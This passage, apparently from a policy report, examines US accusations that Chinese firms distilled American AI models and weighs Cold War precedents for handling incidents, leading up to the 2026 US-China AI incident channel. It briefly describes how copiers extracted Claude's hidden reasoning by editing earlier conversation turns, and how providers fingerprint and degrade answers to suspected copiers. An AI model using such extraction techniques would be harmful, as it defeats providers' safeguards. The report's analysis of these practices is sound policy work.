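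Timing can also be evidence of distillation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is consistent with a company gathering the best available training data, although any heavy user might want the latest version.

Similar outputs are probably the weakest evidence of distillation. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes called itself ChatGPT after its release in December 2024, but a model can pick up that habit from the many ChatGPT answers on the internet. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly sent Claude about 300,000 questions from Moonshot's customers in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies. If so, the two products could have given identical answers even if Moonshot had not trained a model on those replies.

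A provider could get better evidence of copying by marking the answers it gives suspected copiers. US security agencies advise providers to slip stylistic inconsistencies into these answers, which makes them less useful for training, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If a provider kept a private record of the inconsistencies and later found them in a Chinese model, the model's developer would find it hard to claim coincidence. The drawback is that honest customers who look suspicious would get worse answers without knowing it, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out.

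### From a memo to chip rules

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies. The next day, the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns* reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander".

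Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. American commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official, and the Chinese regulator has not commented. On July 23 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, publicly threatened sanctions.

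The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation on September 8, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and, for most of them, listed the American models they had used. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it directed them.

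Some of the dates look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of V3. Even so, the discrepancy gives the accused companies a reason to question the rest of the list, and the agencies have not published the evidence behind it.

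By early December the United States had apparently still not imposed sanctions for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the US had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distillation. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, but for allegedly helping China's military. In April a House committee approved a bill that would allow, but not require, the president to freeze the assets of companies that copy American models.

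The pressure has come from other measures. Anthropic now limits customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped copiers extract Claude's reasoning. Since November 19 the Commerce Department has also required licenses for some overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that, under guidance issued December 1, some operators already providing such services must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. The rule affects some of the same companies, though it is not a punishment for distillation.

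### Fact, rule and weight

The two governments are arguing about what the Chinese companies did, whether it was wrong and how much it helped them. A third party should address these questions separately, because each needs a different kind of help.

An inquiry could establish at least part of what the companies did. Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese developers use American models for training, because some have published papers about it. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Straits Times. The dispute is over covert collection through false accounts. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, while the security agencies say it trained the model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable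 5.

Few rules address whether distillation is wrongful. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself. Anthropic calls it legitimate and notes that leading developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, but breaking a contract is not the same as theft. Copyright offers little help because American law protects only works with a human author. Trade secret law does not cover answers that a company sells to anyone who pays, though it is more likely to cover reasoning that a provider deliberately hides. The false accounts may amount to fraud regardless of what the buyer did with the answers.

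American developers are also accused of double standards, because they trained their own models on books and websites without asking the owners. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes the joke "How the turn tables" in its headline. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The judge had held that the training was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. If anything, that reasoning helps a Chinese company that paid for the answers it trained on.

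The United States and China may agree more than their public statements suggest on which uses of a model are acceptable. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to tell ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of their outputs for training. In Washington, a bill introduced in October would have the government's standards institute, NIST, work with industry to define a distillation attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill would exclude Chinese companies from that work. A mediator could propose a common text, such as one that forbids false accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning but allows open research.

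The hardest of these questions is how much distillation has mattered. Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's article favors sanctions but concedes that the public record does not show how much any one company relies on distillation. The White House accepts that copied models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

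The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a company gained from distillation. The Shanghai researchers needed only a few thousand answers, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped it more than millions of poorly chosen ones helped another company. What happens when distillation becomes harder is more informative. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a person familiar with the matter. This is one anonymous source, but it suggests that distillation mattered to at least one company.

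Computing power probably matters more than distillation for the biggest models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows the updates between flagship models, while a shortage of computing power delays the long training runs that flagships need.

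### Courts, the WTO and a joint inquiry

OpenAI or Anthropic could sue for breach of contract in an American court, though neither seems to have done so. The company would have to show that the Chinese developer itself, not a reseller, had accepted its terms, and then prove its losses. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official permission, so Beijing could keep the training records out of the case and could also make an American judgment hard to collect. Washington cannot veto a private lawsuit but might not welcome one, because the defendant would ask how the provider detects copying, and the court might rule that the copying was lawful. Chinese courts would generally be safer for Beijing, so few American companies would choose to sue there.

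The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears complaints between governments, so Washington would have to complain about China rather than DeepSeek. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect secret business information against dishonest practices, including breach of contract. A model's hidden reasoning might count as secret, but its ordinary answers to users would not. Washington would also have to show that China had failed to protect such information, which is difficult if no American company has asked a Chinese court to do so.

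In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the WTO against American controls on chip exports. The United States replied that the WTO should not judge matters of national security. Trade rules contain an exception for measures that a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, and the United States insists that each member decides for itself whether a measure qualifies. But since 2019 WTO panels, which hear cases first, have claimed the power to review such decisions.

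A WTO panel's ruling might not bind either government, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which has had too few members to hear new cases since December 2019. A government that loses can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did after a 2022 ruling against its steel tariffs. China could do the same with a ruling on distillation. The WTO's director-general can also offer mediation, but both governments would have to accept it, and the United States would expect China to bring up chips.

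A joint technical inquiry would deal only with the facts. Neutral experts could take coded fingerprints of the answers Claude gave the accounts in question, search the Chinese developer's training data for matches at its offices, and report only the number found. Anthropic would not have to reveal its customers' text, nor the developer hand over its data. However, the search would miss translated or reworded answers, and the developer might show the experts a copy of the data with Claude's answers removed. The experts would have to check that the model was trained on the data they saw, perhaps by repeating part of the training.

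Washington would probably refuse because some of its evidence may come from intelligence and because it has already published its conclusion. Beijing would not want foreign experts inside its leading companies, especially when a damaging report could lead directly to sanctions. A promise not to use the findings for sanctions might persuade Beijing, but it would take away Washington's main threat.

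### Trading distillation for chips

The two governments could also make a bargain without settling the facts, in which China stops the covert campaigns and the United States eases its chip controls. Their disagreement about how much distillation matters would make this easier. Suppose that Washington would gain 10 from an end to the campaigns, because it thinks copying explains most of China's progress, and that Beijing would lose only 3, because it thinks copying matters little. A chip concession worth 5 to Beijing would then leave both better off, even if Washington lost 5 by making it.

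The United States and China have bargained over chips before. In July 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked this to a deal over rare-earth magnets. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the two governments discussed AI and trade in September 2026, the American side excluded chip controls, the subject Beijing most wants to reopen.

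Washington has a serious reason for refusing. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips, so a concession on chips could help Chinese developers copy American models as well as train their own. Compliance would also be hard to check, since the evidence is in the logs of American companies that want strict controls, and the copiers can open new accounts. Meanwhile, Congress is considering tighter controls. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a Senate amendment to this year's defense bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China.

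Rented computing power would be safer to offer than chips, because the United States can let a data center's license lapse but cannot take back a chip it has sold. The Commerce Department already decides these licenses case by case, and could renew them for a few months at a time for Chinese companies whose suspicious traffic had stopped. Beijing's main objection would be that its developers would depend on permission that Washington could withdraw based on evidence they had never seen. By accepting the terms, China would also come close to admitting the charge.

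## Military precedents: hotlines, naval incident talks and treaty commissions

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union also accused each other on evidence they didn't want to show, and neither would have accepted an outside judge. They dealt with dangerous incidents and broken treaties without a mediator, using a hotline between the capitals, an agreement between their navies and a commission that heard complaints in secret. The United States and China later set up naval talks of their own, with less success.

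### A line between two capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) reports that the Soviet embassy sent its telegrams by messenger, and that the ambassador later recalled praying the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened that August. It was a teletype link that carried only written messages.

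The *Memorandum of Understanding*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, requires each government to keep its end of the link working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in English, and each side gave the other four sets of teleprinters with a year's spare parts. The link is for emergencies, but the memorandum doesn't oblige leaders to send or answer messages.

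*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) explains that most of the publicly known uses of the hotline came during wars between other countries in which Washington and Moscow had opposing interests. The source for the last use in the table below is Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

| Year | Occasion | What the line carried |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Six-Day War | Twenty messages, including American reassurances and a Soviet threat |
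| 1971 | War between India and Pakistan | An American message meant to keep up pressure on Moscow |
| 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | By Jimmy Carter's own account, the toughest message of his presidency |
| 2016 | American election | A warning from Barack Obama to Vladimir Putin about hacking |

In the 1967 messages, which are now public, President Lyndon Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was trying to restrain Israel. On June 10 Kosygin replied that Johnson's information about a ceasefire in Syria was wrong. He warned that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the two powers might clash, leading to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson sent the Sixth Fleet toward the Syrian coast. The war ended soon afterwards, but the hotline had made the crisis worse for a few hours. Unlike a teletype, a go-between can tone down the messages they carry.

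Miller adds that the two leaders had not used the line in the tense weeks before that war. Once they did, messages moved so fast that the leaders overlooked what their diplomats were learning through slower channels.

### A duty to warn

The hotline gave the two governments a way to talk, and in September 1971 they agreed on some things they had to tell each other. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the full text of that agreement, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement.

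Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons, and must try to make the weapon harmless. Each must also report at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or suffer interference. In both cases the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must give advance notice of planned missile launches that go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. Either side may, but need not, give or request information about lesser nuclear incidents. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

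This is a notification threshold, an agreed level of seriousness above which one party must tell another about an incident. Its weakness is that the government that had the accident also decides whether it was serious enough to report. But because the duty covers unexplained incidents, a government can't wait until it has an explanation. OpenAI spent thirty days checking its facts before it warned Australia about the Medicare portal. Under a rule like this one, it would have had to warn Australia on the first day.

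In 1976 the two governments finished a protocol to speed up notifications under the agreement, and the protocol took effect the following March. It is hard to judge from the public record how well the duty to notify has worked, because the known hotline messages are about wars and politics rather than accidents.

### Rules for two navies

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were bumping each other and aircraft were making mock attacks on ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes near the carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each because they kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. The navy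 chiefs signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the incidents-at-sea rules of conduct. Ships must observe the international rules against collisions, stay well clear of each other and avoid obstructing the other side's formations, especially when aircraft are taking off or landing. A ship may spy on another but may not hamper or endanger it. The rules also forbid simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships and aiming searchlights at the other ship's bridge.

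Ships within sight of each other use agreed international signals to show what they are about to do. Each side also announces dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead, according to FAS. After an incident, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies, so the first complaint does not go through the foreign ministries. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review incidents. The first meeting, in 1973, extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover merchant ships.

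Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel, who led the American side that year, told his delegation not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right. Although the airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel told his counterpart that the Americans were still searching it. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the Soviet admiral then went around Washington telling people how honest Weinel was.

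*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes a harder test of the arrangement in April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy protested to the Soviet attaché about eight incidents around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The navy's chief considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets might then say the United States had broken the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with such complaints. The US delegation went to Moscow but skipped the usual excursions.

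Both sides made complaints. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review. The Soviets had objected to the way American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans had changed their procedures too.

### How much the agreement achieved

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. In 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident, which suggests that the count didn't fall only because the fleets met less often.

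It is hard to show that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement caused the drop in incidents. US-Soviet relations were generally improving that year, and two governments that wanted fewer incidents might have restrained their captains without signing anything. September 1983 provides better evidence because relations were very bad by then. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it gave the navy its own relationship with the US Navy. If so, the Soviet navy had something to lose by breaking the rules, and no outsider had to apply pressure.

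Most of this evidence comes from American officers, however. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, complains that the standard history uses almost no Russian sources, so it can't show whether Soviet officers thought the Americans kept the rules. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* argues that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in a way that suited its own strategy, and that the agreement did not ease the tension between them. That may be true, but a navy acting in its own interest can still avoid collisions.

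The agreement also applied only on the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately rammed two American warships off Crimea. The warships were asserting a right of passage, which Moscow denied, through waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. That summer's annual review had no authority over the dispute, but it gave the American admiral a private occasion to concede to his Soviet counterpart that such operations were needlessly provocative. He recommended backing off. In 1989 the Soviet Union formally accepted the right of passage, and the United States stopped such operations there.

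In the first negotiation, the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans preferred general rules of good conduct. The question has stayed open since. Russian jets have flown very close to American ships, and in 2016 they made several low passes over the USS *Donald Cook*. In July 2017, the two sides were still meeting to discuss violations, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

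### Complaints behind closed doors

In May 1972 the two countries also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each side watched the other with its own satellites and decided for itself whether the other was complying. The treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle complaints.

The commission consisted only of two delegations, each with a commissioner, a deputy, secretaries and as many technical advisers as its government chose to send. Under the treaty, they were to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", exchange information voluntarily and work out procedures for dismantling weapons. They could publish their proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators in a closed hearing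 that this rule had made the talks more candid, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The US government informed a few congressional committees of any understanding the delegations reached.

An American complaint usually began when intelligence analysts noticed unusual Soviet activity. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a working group then studied the activity and the president decided whether to raise it. The Soviet delegation could explain or deny the activity, and the Soviet government could quietly stop it. If the treaty's wording had caused the problem, the delegations could draft a clarification. One clarification, reproduced in FAS's *Standing Consultative Commission*, defines a missile-defense test range and allows the parties to test other weapons there too.

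In 1975 the commission took up an American complaint that the radar of a Soviet antiaircraft system appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests. The treaty forbade testing air defenses for that purpose. The Soviets denied breaking the treaty and said it allowed them to use such radars for range safety and measurement. The activity stopped soon afterwards, and the Soviets did not have to admit anything in public. They complained in turn about shelters that hid American missile silos from their satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller, also without having to admit anything in public.

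To prevent either side from building a nationwide missile defense, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviets were building one deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and it raised the issue in the treaty's commission in 1983. The Soviets answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of the country's edge that would have included Krasnoyarsk. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, conclude that it was plainly an early-warning radar, that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience, and that it had little military value as a missile defense.

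A government can't remove a huge building as quietly as it can switch off a suspicious radar. The quarrel was also public by 1984, when the State Department published its finding. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down the commission and that accusations in the press made useful talks harder. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, told the Los Angeles Times (*Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*) that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, while "the problem is violations".

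Perle had a point. The Americans saw no reason to reward the Soviets for obeying a treaty they had already signed. By the summer of 1988 the Soviets had stopped building the radar, let a congressional team film its empty rooms and offered to dismantle it. In return, they wanted Washington to keep to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That would have restrained President Reagan's plans for missile defense. The American delegation to that year's treaty review had orders to seek the radar's removal but not to negotiate, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. Moscow also complained about American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, and UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks those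 complaints deserve more attention.

The effective pressure came from outside the commission. The United States warned that it would sign no new strategic arms treaties until the Soviets corrected the violation, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it unconditionally. Neutral radar engineers could have refuted the Soviet claim about space tracking years earlier, but the Soviet Union would still have had to decide that new treaties were worth more than keeping the radar.

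### China and the unanswered phone

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provides for yearly talks about safety at sea and in the air but contains no rules of conduct like those in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The same year the two countries agreed on a hotline between their leaders, and in 2008 they added a telephone link between their defense ministries.

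The first big test of the 1998 agreement came on April 1, 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. For the first hours, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls. China held the crew for eleven days, until the ambassador negotiated their release with a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the landing. The maritime talks did not take up the collision until a special meeting in Guam in September, months after the crisis had ended, and discussed it again in Beijing in December.

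In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, but Beijing refused. Ruhl describes the refusal as part of a habit of ignoring crisis channels. He gives a counterexample from 2020, when Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack and General Mark Milley reportedly used the defense link to reassure them.

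Beijing may stay silent partly because it needs time to decide what happened before any official dares to speak. It may also have less interest in making the flights safer because it wants American surveillance near its coast to end. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who advised on investigations under the 1998 agreement, thinks the Soviet agreement worked because both navies wanted free use of the oceans. China and the United States disagree about whether foreign militaries may gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of a coast. Pedrozo complains that Chinese delegates used the yearly talks to object to such operations and to American arms sales to Taiwan.

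China has also been willing to withhold the meetings. In December 2020 its delegation did not appear for a virtual meeting after the two sides disagreed about the agenda. In August 2022 Beijing canceled the talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. By contrast, the US Navy attended its 1980 talks in Moscow despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If either navy had canceled the US-Soviet talks whenever relations worsened, the 1983 harassment might have lasted much longer.

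The talks have continued under President Trump. The two militaries met in April 2025 and again in Hawaii from November 18 to 20, when they discussed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft. The Chinese navy called the November meeting frank and constructive but condemned American patrols near Taiwan and in the South China Sea, according to a Reuters report in 24 Chasa. They planned to meet again in 2026.

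Jones (2019), an American naval officer, wants the two governments to sign a stronger version modeled on the Soviet agreement. Pedrozo objects that an agreement between navies would not bind the vessels behind most of the harassment, which belonged to Chinese civilian agencies between 2005 and 2009 and were later fishing and cargo boats. Even so, Godek and Elmgren take the maritime talks as a model for a similar channel on AI in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*.

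### When nobody is on board

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defense scholars, proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 naval agreement. A US government commission on AI and national security made a similar proposal. States would agree in advance how these systems should behave near another country's forces, because an officer who encounters one may not be able to tell whether it is following orders or malfunctioning.

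The rules of conduct carry over best, because the other side can see on radar how a vessel moves, whoever is steering it. But they would have to be more exact for drones. The 1972 agreement tells captains to stay "well clear" and leaves the distance to their judgment, while a programmer needs a number or a formula. Fixed distances, which Washington rejected in 1972, therefore make more sense for drones. The U.S. Naval Institute article makes a similar case for crewed ships and aircraft, since radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure. Pedrozo fears that China would use minimum distances to push American surveillance away from its coast. Measuring between the two vehicles, rather than from the shore, would avoid most of that problem.

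Signals are harder because, although a drone can show lights and send radio messages, its software has to interpret a warning from the other side or pass it to a remote operator, and an enemy may jam the connection. An agreement could require drones to identify themselves as uncrewed and keep a channel open to a person who can answer for them. Navies will not want to do this on secret missions, since a drone that broadcasts gives away its position.

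Drones also carry no crew, so nobody dies when one crashes, which makes retaliation less likely but harassment more tempting. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The Pentagon then released video from the drone's camera, which was better evidence than most ship captains could have offered in 1972. But only the drone's owner has such recordings, and it will be less eager to share them when its drone was at fault.

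Reporting through attachés needs little change, but a yearly review may be too slow. When a navy agreed to stop a practice in the 1970s, it had to instruct its crews. With drones, it can correct a whole fleet with one software update, and the next update can undo the correction. The parties would have to meet soon after a serious incident and tell each other about any change to how their vehicles behave at close range.

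The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a better model than the 1972 naval agreement for an armed drone that its owner can no longer control. It requires the owner to give warning immediately, even if the cause is unknown, and to try to make the weapon harmless. The naval agreement has no such requirement, because a navy in 1972 could assume that somebody on board would still obey orders.

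## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. By early December there was no public sign that it was operating. It has no third party, so it is closer to the 1971 duty to report nuclear accidents than to mediation. Each government can use it to tell the other what happened, but an alert doesn't settle who was at fault or who should pay.

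### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilize the broader relationship, as climate talks had once done.

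*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the discussion drifted into "political and trade concerns" because the US sent technical experts and China sent political officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes both delegations as generalists. Both conclude that the next talks need people who understand the models and people who can make commitments for their governments. The two sides never held a second round, though in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel lapsed when the American administration changed.

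Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI on May 19, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. Washington issued no matching statement; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

On September 20, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, Bessent made a more specific proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent called this a "notification mechanism", according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Stanciuc adds that Bessent presented it as a means of communication rather than a treaty. The Chinese account of that day's talks listed AI among the topics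 but did not address the proposal.

Beijing accepted within the week. Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, and two days later both governments published what they had agreed on.

### What is in writing

The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, contains the same two commitments but uses the term AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry said it "respects the US side's wording".

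The two texts match, which the governments did not achieve in May. Both are very short, and neither defines an incident or names an office to send and receive the alerts.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how each side tests models before release and keeps human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was operational.

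The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention the incident channel, a separate session of the dialogue or military decisions.

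Bessent is the only public source for what the presidents agreed about military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he told CNBC the day after the meeting that they had agreed on human involvement. He(said in one version that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses its target, while the second would let the drone choose alone if a person had started the operation. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included either version.

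Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The best list of unsettled questions comes from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which on October 2 discussed what negotiators planned to take up in November. The questions included which situations count as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The account also said the mechanism should be more than a verbal promise. If that reflects the Chinese government's position, Beijing wants firmer duties than Bessent described in September.

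Staffing is also unsettled, and Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but developers work with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little experience with AI. In China, at least half a dozen ministries and agencies have a claim on the subject, and none is clearly in charge of judging how dangerous a frontier model is.

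### Working it out unofficially

Some of these questions will probably come up first in Track Two talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials from different countries. Think tanks and universities usually run them. Participants can try out an idea without committing their governments, and a government that dislikes the result can ignore it.

KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* gives an example from Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. After Beijing cut off military talks in August 2022, neither side had an easy way to propose restarting them. American officials used Track Two meetings to float ideas about who should talk, at what level and on which topics, then took the results into official channels to negotiate. At their 2023 summit in California, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks.

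The unofficial talks helped in that case because the question was practical and both governments already had some interest in an answer. It is harder to show that the talks changed anyone's mind. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons would have been impossible without years of quiet Track Two discussion. He took part in such talks, so he may overrate them, but few outsiders can tell.

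These talks seem well suited to defining an AI incident. Engineers from both countries could go through past break-ins and say which ones they would have wanted to hear about. But someone in government has to act on the result, and some participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages less with the talks than its predecessors did. Scott Kennedy, who helps run some of them, says they can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

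### A standing dialogue or a narrow channel

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has produced two designs, and Karson Elmgren worked on both.

The larger proposal is the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, which Godek and Elmgren modeled on the military maritime talks. The two governments would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents and set up procedures for notifying each other. They would routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and their own rules, and after an incident they would consult and review what had happened.

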